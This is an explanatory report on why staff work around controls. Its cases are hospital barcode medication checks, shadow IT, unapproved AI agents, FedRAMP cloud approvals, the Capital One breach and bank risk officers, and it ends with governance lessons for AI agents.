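Many hospitals have a technical control against giving a patient the wrong drug. The nurse scans the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the drug's packaging, and a computer compares both with the prescription. If either doesn't match, the computer sounds an alert. The nurse can correct the mistake or override the alert and record a reason.

In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied how nurses used these systems at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff and hospital leaders, attended meetings about the systems, and took part in a formal analysis of how they could fail. They also examined a month of override logs from four of the hospitals, covering 307,698 occasions when a nurse gave a drug.

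The researchers found 15 types of workaround. In seven, staff skipped a step, such as checking the label or scanning the patient. In one, they recorded a drug as given before the patient had taken it. In the other seven, they took steps the hospital had not authorised. Nurses carried several patients' drugs at once, scanned one tablet twice instead of scanning two tablets, or muted the alarm so it wouldn't wake anyone. Some stuck copies of patients' barcodes to doorframes and carts, or wore them on their belts, and scanned those instead of the wristbands.

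The researchers listed 31 probable causes, many of them mundane. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, batteries died, and some computer carts were too big to fit through the door of a patient's room. The pharmacy might send two 20-milligram tablets when the scanner would accept only a single 40-milligram one. Sometimes a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode itself. The list also included understaffing, but a hospital with enough nurses would still have had most of these problems.

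Nurses overrode alerts for 4.2% of patients and 10.3% of medications. For 24,620 of the 31,772 medication overrides, they reported that the barcode would not scan but did not say why. They wrote that scanning was unnecessary in only three entries. Nurses may have chosen the most acceptable excuse, but the researchers had also seen torn labels and dead batteries.

The override rates leave out some of the most dangerous workarounds. When a nurse scanned a copy of a barcode on a doorframe, the computer recorded a correct match, although nobody had checked who was in the bed. A company could misread its own logs in the same way. Suppose the retailer's payment system requires a clerk's approval for any refund above $100, but the team keeps one clerk's login open on a shared computer so that customers don't have to wait. The log will show an authorised clerk's approval for every large refund, even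 if someone else approved it.

Even so, the barcode checks were useful. Over one year, staff at the four hospitals apparently changed what they were doing in response to 23,828 alerts, nearly four for every 1,000 times they gave a drug or identified a patient. A hospital that scrapped the scanners because nurses worked around them would have lost those corrections. Some workarounds were sensible, such as giving an urgent drug without stopping to scan it. Koppel and colleagues did not measure harm to patients, so they could not say which workarounds mattered most. They recommend making the policy easier to follow than to work around, with rare exceptions.

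A later Dutch study comes closer to measuring the effect of pressure. For *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020) sent observers to accompany 272 nurses at four hospitals. The nurses knew someone was watching, but not exactly what the observers were recording. Nurses used at least one workaround in 62.7% of 5,793 cases. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on shifts with six or more patients per nurse as on shifts with five or fewer. If nurses on the quieter shifts used workarounds half the time, for example, those on the busier shifts would use them about 85% of the time.

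Staffing may not explain all of that difference. The hospitals averaged from four to seven patients per nurse, but each used different software, and the busier ones may have had worse software. An earlier analysis of the same observations linked workarounds to medication errors.

Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, observed 91 shifts at two Australian hospitals and also talked to the nurses. Some nurses denied using or tolerating workarounds that the researchers routinely saw, so interviews alone would have missed some of this behaviour. Others regarded workarounds as both the mark of an expert nurse and unsafe rule-breaking. Managers who ask staff whether they follow a procedure should expect similar answers, particularly from people who are proud of getting the job done.

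### Why shadow IT arises and what it produces

The nurses and most of the office workers were misusing or avoiding official systems, whereas shadow IT involves bringing in unofficial ones. Haag and Eckhardt (2017), in *Shadow IT*, point out that people don't always do this to get around an obstacle. An employee may join a WhatsApp group because everyone else on the team is in it, and better official software would not necessarily change that.

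*Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 107 academic works on the subject. The most common causes, each cited in 41% of the works, were shortcomings in official systems and poor understanding between the IT department and the rest of the business. Employees' own motivation and the example of their peers appeared in 30%, and slow responses from IT in 21%. These percentages count publications, so they reflect what researchers chose to write about as well as what happens in companies. Many of the works are case studies, and the review found that 55 of the 107 were not based on any established theory.

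Some demand for shadow IT would probably exist even with an excellent IT department, because no department can build tools in advance for problems nobody has had yet. According to a review by Raković, Sakal and colleagues, also called *Shadow IT*, employees mostly use shadow IT for non-routine problems that the official system has no function for.

Shadow IT can be valuable. Of the works that Klotz and colleagues reviewed, a third mention productivity gains and a quarter mention innovation. In one company, employees built a web platform that combined construction drawings, order scheduling and calculations, and sales staff and engineers used it to handle orders. But a third of the works also mention security or privacy risks, and others describe inconsistent data, duplicated effort, and systems that depend on the one person who built them. If the only person who understands such a platform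 leaves, sales staff may be unable to process orders.

Whether people notice the risks depends partly on their job. Klotz and colleagues cite research by Khalil and colleagues, who interviewed ten IT managers and ten business managers about cloud services. All ten IT managers mentioned security threats, but only four business managers were concerned about them. A sponsor who plays down the danger of an unapproved tool may therefore sincerely believe it is small.

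*Shadow IT Transformation in the Post Pandemic Digital Workplace*, a review of 67 studies, describes how the reasons for using shadow IT shifted from convenience to keeping the business running during the pandemic, and then to improving how the company works. It's hard for a security department to argue that nobody needs a tool that has kept the business going through a crisis.

### How companies brought it under control

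Banning shadow IT is the simplest response, but Haag and Eckhardt expect bans to backfire, because people who use shadow IT to get past one obstacle will face a larger one and may hide what they do. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test. Klotz and colleagues think a complete ban is usually unreasonable but accept that it may suit critical processes and highly regulated businesses.

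Recent evidence on bans is mixed. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) reports interviews covering 27 organisations that run critical infrastructure. Only one reported no unapproved use of AI, and it credited early, comprehensive blocking of unapproved tools. This is its own account, and some staff may have been using AI on their own phones, but it is a reason to distinguish a technical block from a written rule. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Samsung told its staff to stop using generative AI when it learned that some of them had put sensitive code into a public chatbot. A ban like that depends on staff obeying it unless the company also blocks the tools.

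Companies can also explain the rules better, but this helps only people who don't know them. Dittes and colleagues, cited by Klotz and colleagues, found that 80% of employees who violated IT standards were unaware of doing so. Okta's survey suggests that few users of unapproved AI tools are unaware that they are breaking the rules, so training would do little for most of them.

To find shadow IT, companies scan employees' devices for unfamiliar software, monitor network traffic, survey staff and look through help-desk requests. Employees can evade monitoring, but they have a reason to come forward if the IT department offers to support what they have built. After finding a system, the company can shut it down, replace it, take it over or leave it with the team that uses it.

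Organisations can also offer an approved alternative, but the evidence that this works is weaker than one might expect. Klotz and colleagues cite research in which users and non-users of a shadow system found the official system equally useful, which suggests that improving the official system would not have brought the shadow system's users back. At the critical infrastructure organisations, unapproved AI use continued after approved tools arrived. An opinion article in TechRadar, however, says that unauthorised use fell by 89% at a healthcare system that replaced its AI ban with approved tools. The article doesn't explain how the fall was measured, and its author works for Resilience, which sells cyber insurance.

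The last approach is to share ownership. Researchers call a system "business-managed IT" when a business unit runs it openly, with the IT department's agreement. The IT department might provide the platform and handle security while the unit designs the application. Zimmermann, Rentrop and Felden (2017) found that dividing tasks this way turned shadow IT into an activity the company could control. Klotz and colleagues suggest moving critical systems to the IT department and leaving those of limited scope with the business unit. There is less evidence about whether these arrangements reduce security incidents than about how they work.

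### What changes when the software can act

The reasons for shadow IT apply to AI agents in much the same way. Teams at FinCo went back to unapproved tools because approval was slow, much as office workers had borrowed logins because access took too long to set up. Agents also suit the non-routine jobs that official software doesn't cover.

An employee who opens an unapproved file-sharing account mainly risks exposing the files she puts there, but an agent connected to her mailbox with broad permissions may be able to read every message, write to customers and delete records. A colleague may catch a wrong number in a homemade spreadsheet before anyone uses it, whereas an agent may act on one before anyone checks it.

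Agents can also be harder to find. According to TechRadar's article, an email that an agent sends with a user's permissions looks just like one from the user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes unregistered agents that work through access an employee has delegated, shared keys or credentials stored on a computer. Similarly, with the borrowed logins at the multinational, the company's records would have shown the wrong person doing the work. Scanning laptops for unfamiliar programs won't reveal an agent that runs on a vendor's servers.

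Speed makes this worse. Suppose the retailer checks for unapproved systems every three months, and a team leader connects a small refund agent at a random time between checks. On average, the agent will run for about six and a half weeks before the next check. At 50 refunds a day, it will have issued more than 2,000 by then.

Unapproved agents may not be common everywhere yet. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* found no evidence of them at the 27 organisations it studied, where interviewees mostly described casual chatbot use. However, these organisations are in cautious industries, and interviewees could report only what they knew about. Illumio's survey did find unapproved connections elsewhere.

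The main lesson is to find out why people avoid a control before adding another. A reviewer who spent a day with the refund clerks might find that they share a login because the approval screen times out, which is much easier to fix than a culture of rule-breaking. Speed and convenience also matter. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that heavy governance leads people to run agents in secret, and recommends quick registration that gives each agent only the access it needs. Nobody seems to have tested this design argument in a working company, but it fits what the nurses and office workers did.

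A company still needs to find the agents its employees use, but it should look instead at which outside applications hold OAuth grants and which keys are in use, because even an agent that nobody paid for needs some form of access. Such a check can find grants like the Vercel employee's "Allow All" grant.

Tolerating a homemade system until it proves its worth is riskier with agents than it was with spreadsheets. A company could, for instance, let employees try agents freely on copies of data but block access to live systems until someone has reviewed the request. The hospitals' experience suggests the block needs a fast route for exceptions, or employees will start giving their agents a colleague's password.

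Shared ownership may suit agents even better than it suited older software. The customer service team knows which refunds are legitimate, so it can write the refund policy and check the agent's decisions. The IT department can manage the agent's limits and give it a separate account, so the log shows whether the agent or a clerk paid a refund.

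## What public records show about cloud adoption

Nurses and office workers can keep quiet about their workarounds, but government auditors and bank regulators can demand documents. Some of the most useful records come from when organisations rushed to move from their own servers to cloud services, which a provider runs on its own computers and customers use over the internet. Leaders wanted the savings quickly then too, and reviewers often had to judge services that their colleagues were already using.

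### Cloud First and FedRAMP

In 2011, the Obama administration's Cloud First policy required federal agencies to use cloud services "whenever a secure, reliable, cost-effective" option existed. The administration also created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) to check that the services were secure. Until then, each agency had vetted services on its own, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal rules differently. Under FedRAMP, a provider would go through one standard review, and agencies could reuse the results.

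*Cloud Computing Security* (2019), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, describes the approval process for cloud services. An accredited outside firm first tested the provider's controls. The service then took one of two routes. Either a board of chief information officers from three agencies gave it provisional approval, or a single agency sponsored it, reviewed the evidence and sent that evidence to FedRAMP's office. Any other agency that wanted the service was supposed to read the same evidence, decide whether the risk was acceptable and sign a letter.

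FedRAMP's small office could not keep up with demand, according to the news organisation ProPublica. Agencies were under pressure to move to the cloud, and some joined cloud providers in complaining about FedRAMP's reviewers. Many agencies reviewed products themselves, using FedRAMP's standards.

### Unauthorised services at 15 of 24 agencies

The Office of Management and Budget required federal agencies to authorise all their cloud services, except some private systems, through the federal security programme FedRAMP by June 2014. The Government Accountability Office later surveyed 24 major agencies, and 15 reported using services that lacked FedRAMP authorisation. One agency used 90 such services, and the other 14 used 157 in total. Seven agencies said they used only authorised services, and two did not answer.

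In the same survey, 23 agencies reported 590 FedRAMP authorisations. If each covered one service, about three in ten services in use were unauthorised. This is a rough estimate because GAO did not verify the 590 figure, and the counts of authorisations and services may not be in the same unit.

These are survey answers, but GAO took more care than most pollsters do. Each agency's chief information officer or chief information security officer had to approve the response. GAO also asked the providers, and 31 of the 47 that replied said agencies had used their unauthorised services in the 2017 fiscal year. Agencies have little reason to exaggerate rule-breaking to an auditor who reports to Congress, so the true number is more likely to be above the reported one than below it.

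Officials at two agencies said they could not find an authorised provider that met their needs. An official at another agency said the authorisation process was too expensive for providers, who would not start it without enough federal customers, but those customers were supposed to wait for the authorisation. Some services without FedRAMP authorisation had still been reviewed. One agency issued its own approval because a provider was taking so long to get through FedRAMP. Another considered some of its services private and therefore exempt, but said it had checked them against FedRAMP's requirements.

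GAO also blamed OMB, which had neither monitored whether agencies followed the rule nor held them accountable for breaking it. As in the queue example, even a short wait makes skipping the review worthwhile when there is almost no penalty for doing so.

OMB looked at data on authorised services, but this could not show how many services had skipped the process. The 24 agencies' authorisations rose from 390 to 926 between June 2017 and July 2019, which looked like success. In *Cloud Security* (2024), GAO reported that authorisations had risen by about another 60% by April 2023. Nine agencies were still using unauthorised services, almost ten years after the deadline, and OMB still had not put adequate monitoring in place. The fall from 15 agencies to nine suggests slow progress, though GAO's summary does not say how many unauthorised services they were using.

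For the 2019 audit, GAO also examined four agencies' paperwork for ten systems that relied on FedRAMP-approved services. Nine of the ten security plans did not fully describe the controls in place, and only three of the systems had complete summaries of the control tests. One system, which belonged to the agency that runs FedRAMP, the General Services Administration (GSA), had no test summary for 17 controls.

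A control may have been in place even where its summary was missing, and GAO warned against generalising from ten systems. Officials blamed some of the gaps on unclear guidance. But an executive who relied on the authorisation alone could not have known whether anyone had tested the agency's share of the controls.

### How Microsoft's GCC High won approval

GCC High is a set of Microsoft cloud services, including email, for sensitive government data. In March 2026, ProPublica published an investigation of GCC High's approval, based on internal FedRAMP documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. The Justice Department had done its own review of GCC High and approved it by early 2020. FedRAMP's office began a separate review in April 2020.

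The reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how it encrypted data moving between servers. When the company said this was too difficult to do for every service, they suggested starting with email. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where it encrypted and decrypted the data. Similar requests and replies continued for three years, and one former reviewer said they "never got past Exchange," the email service.

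FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review in October 2023 and told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted approval. His staff had held 18 technical sessions and spent 480 hours on the review. That averages less than three hours a week over three and a half years, so most of the delay was waiting.

Agencies could use GCC High during the review, and it had spread across the government and to defence contractors. Melinda Rogers, who had approved it for the Justice Department, would have been the official responsible if it had suffered a serious breach without FedRAMP's approval. At a meeting in December 2023, she sided with Microsoft and criticised FedRAMP's work, according to two people who attended. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says the hiring was unrelated to her decisions about GCC High.

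A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which examined only two of the many services. The team found fundamental problems, including with how promptly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP nevertheless authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a cover report warning of unknown risks. The team explained the decision in its summary: "Not issuing an authorization would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H."

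Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation", fixed problems where possible and met the conditions of the approval. It also said FedRAMP had never given it the team's critical feedback. John Bergin, who represented Microsoft in the talks, blamed the lack of a diagram standard, although former reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied that level of detail. Kratos, the firm Microsoft paid to assess GCC High, said Microsoft had submitted every required diagram and stood by its recommendation.

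GSA did not answer questions about GCC High but said FedRAMP had undergone significant reforms since 2020. The Justice Department declined to comment on the meeting. The department had some reason to support GCC High because it considered the cloud an improvement on the government's old data centres.

The written summary supports the former reviewers' account, though they may want to justify their side of a long quarrel. When ProPublica read the findings to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning". The reviewers' main complaint was that they could not tell whether GCC High was secure, so the findings do not show that it was insecure.

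### Refusing a product that people already use

Suppose a cloud product would save each agency $100,000, but a possible flaw in it has an expected cost of $300,000. If a reviewer refuses it before anyone installs it, each agency is $200,000 better off. If the agencies have already installed it and replacing it would cost each one $400,000, refusing it would cost each agency $500,000, including the lost savings, to avoid an expected loss of $300,000. The reviewer should then approve it, even though she should have refused it before it was installed.

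These numbers are invented, and the number of agencies does not affect the result, because each additional agency that would have to replace the product is also exposed to the flaw. A reviewer who counts the disruption to existing users should therefore also count their exposure. In practice, she will probably give the disruption more weight because it is certain and immediate, whereas the flaw may never cause harm.

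Wide use also gives more people a reason to press for approval. The Pentagon required its contractors' cloud products to meet FedRAMP standards, and some contractors using GCC High began to worry about losing their contracts. Pentagon officials then called FedRAMP to ask about the delay. None of these people needed the authority to overrule the reviewers. Conrad had already ended the review once, and agencies had kept using the product.

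A reviewer in this position can let existing customers continue, bar new ones and set a date for the missing evidence, rather than choosing between full approval and immediate removal. It would be better to limit use during the review. If the retailer let its refund agent handle only 20 refunds a day until the security review ended, the clerks would still be in their jobs and rejecting the agent would cause little disruption.

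### FedRAMP in 2025 and 2026

FedRAMP lost much of its staff and budget early in the second Trump administration. By March 2026, it had roughly two dozen employees and a $10 million budget, its lowest in a decade, while it was approving products at a record pace. People who had worked there told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp. In May 2026, FedRAMP announced in its *Public Preview of the Consolidated Rules for 2026* that it would hire more cloud security engineers.

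The government also describes FedRAMP's job more narrowly than before. A 2024 White House memorandum called for it to conduct "rigorous reviews" of providers' systems. GSA told ProPublica that its role was "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. Agencies often lack the staff for a thorough review, so they may still treat FedRAMP's approval as a finding that a service is secure enough.

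FedRAMP has been developing a faster process called 20x since 2025 and opened it to providers generally in summer 2026. *Propelling Change* (2026) sets June 2027 as the end of new applications under the old process. Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that 20x measures a product's security by its results instead of relying on written descriptions. This could prevent another dispute over diagrams if the measures cover what reviewers need to know.

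Under FedRAMP 20x, a provider no longer needs an agency sponsor, according to Schellman, a firm that assesses cloud providers. FedRAMP can therefore judge a product before any agency depends on it, which it could not do with GCC High. But the change also removes a separate review by an agency that knows what it wants to use the product for.

Agencies can still commit to a cloud vendor before its service is certified. The Department of Veterans Affairs has said that vendors can win its cloud contracts without an existing FedRAMP certification, as Edwards (2026) reports in *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*. FedRAMP's draft rules in *Agency Use* (2026) required agencies to complete their own authorisation before using a service, but an agency that has already signed a contract has more reason to want a favourable review.

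FedRAMP now calls its approval a "certification" because, according to its *What's Changing in 2026*, too many people had taken "authorization" to mean that the whole government had accepted the risk. It also abolished the plans in which providers listed weaknesses and promised to fix them, because these "were mostly used to accept weakness for an extended period of time anyway". Providers will instead keep a list of accepted weaknesses. The list is more transparent, but it could make it easier to leave a weakness in place, since the old plans were supposed to include a date for fixing it.

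AI companies are among the first to use the new process. In autumn 2026, Perplexity became the first company to get a full 20x certification at Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government have certifications from the pilot phase, and nearly 100 products, including some from Anthropic, have started the process. FedRAMP says that agencies already use the pilot-certified products widely, but that it lacks the data to show this properly. OMB lacked similar data in 2019. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (2026), ProPublica reporter Renee Dudley argues that the government's enthusiasm for AI follows the same pattern as its earlier push into the cloud.

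### Capital One's move to the cloud

Capital One, a large American bank, began moving its systems to the cloud in 2015, according to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*. In 2019, an intruder broke into its data on Amazon's cloud. Banking Dive reported that the breach affected more than 106 million accounts. US prosecutors said that a misconfigured firewall had let the intruder obtain credentials for a role that could read the stored files. The same mistake would have done much less damage if the firewall's role had lacked access to customer data.

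In August 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, fined Capital One $80 million, or about 75 cents per affected account. The fine was for failing to assess the risks before moving to the cloud and failing to fix the problems promptly (OCC, 2020). The OCC gave the bank credit for notifying customers and working to correct the problems.

In the *Consent Order* (2020) that accompanied the fine, the OCC found that the bank had no effective way of assessing the risks when it began moving its systems to the cloud in about 2015. The bank also lacked appropriate network security, protection against data loss, and procedures for dealing with alerts. Its internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses and did not clearly report those they found to the board's audit committee. In some cases where the auditors did raise concerns, "the Board failed to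 take effective actions to hold management accountable".

Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy could explain why warnings did not reach the directors, but not why the directors did too little about the concerns that did reach them. The OCC did not publish those concerns or give the directors' reasons. The directors may have believed a manager who promised to fix the problem later, or thought the problem was minor.

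Capital One settled through the consent order without admitting or denying the findings. The findings are still stronger evidence than an anonymous leak, because the OCC examines banks from the inside and the bank's directors signed the order. The order is good evidence that the bank moved to the cloud before it had adequate controls, but it does not show that the bank was in a hurry to make money from the cloud or that a better assessment in 2015 would have prevented the 2019 breach.

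The OCC required changes at several points where a warning could get lost.

| Problem | Required change |
|---|---|
| The bank moved systems before assessing the risks properly | Send the OCC's examiner a full risk assessment before any material technology change |
| Auditors missed weaknesses | Check whether management's list of technology is complete, and look for gaps in audit coverage |
| The audit committee did not get a clear account | Report late or ineffective repairs to the committee |
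| The board did not hold managers accountable | Make managers explain why they have not fixed important problems |

The OCC also told the bank to either fix the gaps its control tests revealed or "appropriately approve control gaps as a risk acceptance". Managers could no longer ignore a gap until people forgot it, and a sponsor could not easily avoid the examiner.

Capital One kept using the cloud after the intervention. Its finance chief said after the breach that the company was "all in", and the OCC has since released it from the order. This suggests that strict review before launch is compatible with large-scale adoption. However, the public record does not show how much the changes cost, how far they delayed projects, or whether they reduced incidents. The company also made the changes only after a breach, five years after its move to the cloud began.

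### Safe settings by default

A cloud provider can change the default settings for all its new customers, while a bank regulator's order to improve applies to one bank. Amazon's storage service, which opened in 2006, keeps files in containers called buckets. New buckets have always been private by default, but customers could open them to the whole internet, and many did so by mistake. In 2018, Amazon introduced a setting that blocks public access even if someone makes that mistake. Since April 2023, the block has been on for all new buckets, and a customer who wants a public one has to turn it off.

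This default would not have protected Capital One, because the intruder had working credentials and did not need a public bucket. A more relevant change came in November 2019, when Amazon released a safer version of the service that gives credentials to programs running on its servers. The new version makes those credentials harder to steal, but customers had to switch to it themselves. Amazon began making it the default for newly introduced types of server in mid-2024, almost five years later.

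Cloud providers have also made some controls mandatory. Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get in. In 2024, Amazon began requiring it for the root user, the most powerful login on a cloud account, starting with the accounts that large customers use to manage all their other accounts.

Google has published one of the few measurements of the effect of such a change. After automatically turning on two-step login for more than 150 million people, it reported in 2022 that the number of compromised accounts among them had fallen by half. These were mostly personal accounts, and Google had started with people whose settings made the change easy. It also compared the same users before and after, so other improvements could explain part of the fall. But a training campaign probably could not have reached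 so many people so quickly.

The evidence on storage is less encouraging. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found that the block on public access covered nearly four-fifths of the buckets it examined in 2024, up from less than three-quarters a year earlier. The share of public buckets stayed at about 1.5%. Some of these held files meant to be public, such as website images, and others predated the new default, so the figures cannot show how many accidents the default prevented.

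Safe default settings suit companies under pressure because a team rushing to launch will usually leave the settings as they are. Making the system less safe would take time, and is often more trouble than it is worth. The compliance budget model also supports using defaults, since they do not use up employees' patience.

### Which agent controls could become defaults

A provider can set some controls on AI agents in advance because those controls are similar enough across companies, but others depend on facts only the customer knows.

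| Control | What a provider could set | What the company must decide |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth grants | Block outside apps until an administrator approves them | Which apps to approve, and for whom |
| Least privilege | Start agents with read-only access and remove unused permissions | Which records and actions the job requires |
| Credentials | Give each agent its own account and short-lived keys | Who is responsible for the agent |
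| Approval prompts | Require one before a payment or deletion | Which payments need a person, and how many one person can check |
| Logs | Turn them on and store them where the agent cannot change them | Who reads them and what should raise an alarm |
| Spending limits | Set a low daily limit | How much the business can afford to lose |

A vendor could supply the refund limit that the retailer's reviewers wanted and set it to a cautious starting value, but it could not know whether the same limit would suit both a shop selling socks and one selling sofas. The retailer would still have to test the agent on its own orders and decide who could accept the remaining risk.

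Mandatory multi-factor login does not work well for agents because it protects the moment when a person signs in, while an agent usually works with a key or an OAuth token that somebody approved earlier. An intruder who steals the token may never have to log in. Short-lived tokens and narrow permissions would limit the damage, and a provider could make both the default.

Providers may be slower to restrict agents than they were to restrict storage. Amazon lost little by blocking public buckets, since customers pay to store files whether or not the files are public. An agent that starts with almost no access is less useful in a demonstration, so its vendor may lose the sale. Google and Microsoft leave many agent features on unless an administrator turns them off, and Vercel tightened its default only after its breach. A large customer could require safe default settings in its contract without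 waiting for a breach.

New defaults also do little to protect systems already running. Amazon's 2023 change did not apply to existing buckets, because closing them automatically could have broken websites that relied on them. If a vendor tightened its settings for new agents, the retailer's refund agent would probably keep all the permissions it had gained until someone at the retailer removed them.

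## Statistical studies of independent risk officers and change approval

Taking permissions away from a working agent annoys the people who rely on it, so whoever does it needs the authority to insist. A bank's chief risk officer (CRO), the executive in charge of risk across the whole bank, has a similar job. Some CROs have far more influence than others, and economists have tested whether banks with influential CROs have smaller losses. Software researchers have studied a different check, in which people outside a team approve each change to its software, and have found little sign that it prevents failures.

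### Measuring a risk officer's influence

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built a yearly index of how strong and independent risk management was at 72 listed American bank holding companies (companies that own banks). These companies held 78% of US banking assets in 2007. The index combines six facts, mostly from the companies' public filings.

| Item in the index | Average across banks and years |
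|---|---|
| The bank has a CRO or equivalent | 81% |
| The CRO is an executive officer | 40% |
| The CRO is among the five best-paid executives | 21% |
| The CRO's pay, without shares and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay | 31% |
| An independent director on the committee that oversees risk has worked in finance | 31% |
| That committee meets more often than the average one | 44% |

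The researchers used a statistical method to set the weight of each item. They had to estimate some chief risk officers' pay, because companies have to publish pay only for their five best-paid executives.

The main measure of harm was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The typical figure was 4.7%. Banks one standard deviation higher on the index (roughly the gap between an average bank and one in the top sixth) had 5% to 13% lower tail risk the following year, depending on the method. A 13% reduction would bring the typical fall from 4.7% to 4.1%.

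To study the financial crisis, Ellul and Yerramilli used each bank's average index for 2005 and 2006. Banks whose index was one standard deviation higher had about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. Banks with a higher index also had fewer bad loans and better profits. They seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities too, but that difference disappeared once the researchers controlled more fully for bank size. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against applying the crisis figures to ordinary years.

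Banks with a higher index also had better share returns during the crisis, but not in other years. A chief executive who cared mainly about the share price would therefore have had little reason to strengthen the CRO's position in those other years.

### Whether cautious banks choose strong risk officers

A cautious bank might take few risks and also appoint a powerful chief risk officer, who would then get the credit for the bank's caution. There is some evidence of this, since banks with above-median tail risk in 1998, when a financial crisis in Russia caused heavy losses, had weaker risk management in later years. They did not strengthen it more than other banks did.

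Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this explanation out by comparing each bank with itself in different years, which removes the influence of anything permanent, such as a cautious culture. This method produced the 13% estimate. But it doesn't rule out the influence of other changes within a bank. For example, a new chief executive might cut risk and promote the CRO in the same year.

To deal with that, the researchers predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had raised theirs between 1998 and 2000. A bank's later change of attitude cannot have caused those earlier decisions at other banks. The predicted index was still linked to lower tail risk. However, banks of similar size tend to have similar businesses and supervisors, and whatever pushed them to strengthen risk management may also have pushed them to take fewer risks. The link also remained after the researchers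 allowed for each bank's tail risk in the previous two years. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that changing attitudes to risk cannot "entirely" explain their results, which seems about right.

It is less clear which of the index's six items matter. When the study tested the CRO's relative pay and the directors' oversight separately, again comparing each bank with itself, neither had a statistically significant link with tail risk. A company that raised its CISO's pay because of this study would be copying one of the six items without knowing whether that item contributed to the result.

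### Reporting to the board or the chief executive

A chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive may have to object to the plans of the person who decides her bonus. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) tested whether this matters, using data on reporting lines at 85 large American banks. The banks' shares lost 26% on average between July 2007 and December 2008.

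The CRO reported directly to the board at seven of the banks and to the chief executive at six. After allowing for differences such as size and capital, share returns at the seven were 24 percentage points higher than at the remaining 72 banks, while those at the six were 28 points lower.

The direction of these results makes sense, but the size is hard to believe. A different reporting line is unlikely to make a difference of 52 points, and with only 13 banks in the two groups, one or two collapses could account for much of the gap. Oddly, the six banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive also did worse than banks that disclosed neither arrangement. Those six may have had other problems, and Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no valid statistical way to rule this out.

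In the larger sample of 372 banks, there was no clear difference in returns between banks with a CRO among their top executives and those without. Risk committees were associated with higher returns only if they met often. In one estimate, having a committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, but each meeting in 2006 was associated with returns about 5 points higher, so a committee had to meet at least seven times for a bank's predicted returns to exceed those of a bank without one. The average committee met about four times. These figures come from only about 20 banks with committees, but they are a reason to ask how often a committee meets before counting it as a control.

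### When the law required a risk officer

Rules under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks above these thresholds that had to make the changes with those that had already made them.

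Fourteen banks had to add or improve a committee, and 38 already had one. Daily swings in share prices shrank by about the same amount in both groups. Banks just above the $10 billion threshold were no less risky than those just below it. The later journal version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, also found no evidence that the required committees or CROs affected risk.

Only four banks had to appoint a CRO, and their share prices ended up more volatile than expected from the 19 comparison banks, by about 23% of the typical level. This is poor evidence that CROs cause risk, because volatility had risen more during the crisis at the banks that already had a CRO and so had further to fall afterwards. The difference was no longer significant without the data from 2008 and 2009.

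The conflict with Ellul and Yerramilli is smaller than it looks. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could see whether a bank had an executive with "risk" in the title, but not whether that person had the required expertise or reporting line. A bank could have complied without giving its new CRO any power. The rules also required CROs to report to both the chief executive and the risk committee, which combines the reporting line that did well in Aebi and colleagues' study with the one that did badly.

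A CRO might even encourage risk. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) studied banks' use of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. According to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), those of the 157 largest US banks that had a CRO were far more likely to hold too many of the riskiest new kinds. The researchers suggest that CROs wanted the highest return for a given level of risk, and derivatives seemed to offer it. A University of Toronto article gives Pernell's other explanation, that managers elsewhere in the bank became less careful because they thought someone else was now handling risk. The head of customer service might well do the same if the retailer appointed an AI risk officer. The derivatives finding and Ellul and Yerramilli's result can both be true, because a bank can hold more derivatives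 without losing money on them.

### Security executives and breaches

CISOs do a job closer to the one that AI agents require, but the evidence about them is much weaker. Forrester's *Five Reasons Why CISOs Should Report To CEOs* compares security decision-makers by their team's place in the company. Among those with teams under the chief executive, 19% estimated that their company had suffered three to five breaches, compared with 29% of those under the IT department and 27% of those under a risk department.

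The published comparison covers only one range of breach counts, so it leaves out companies with one breach or ten. The figures also give little support to the idea that a CISO needs independence from IT, because teams in risk departments did almost as badly as teams in IT.

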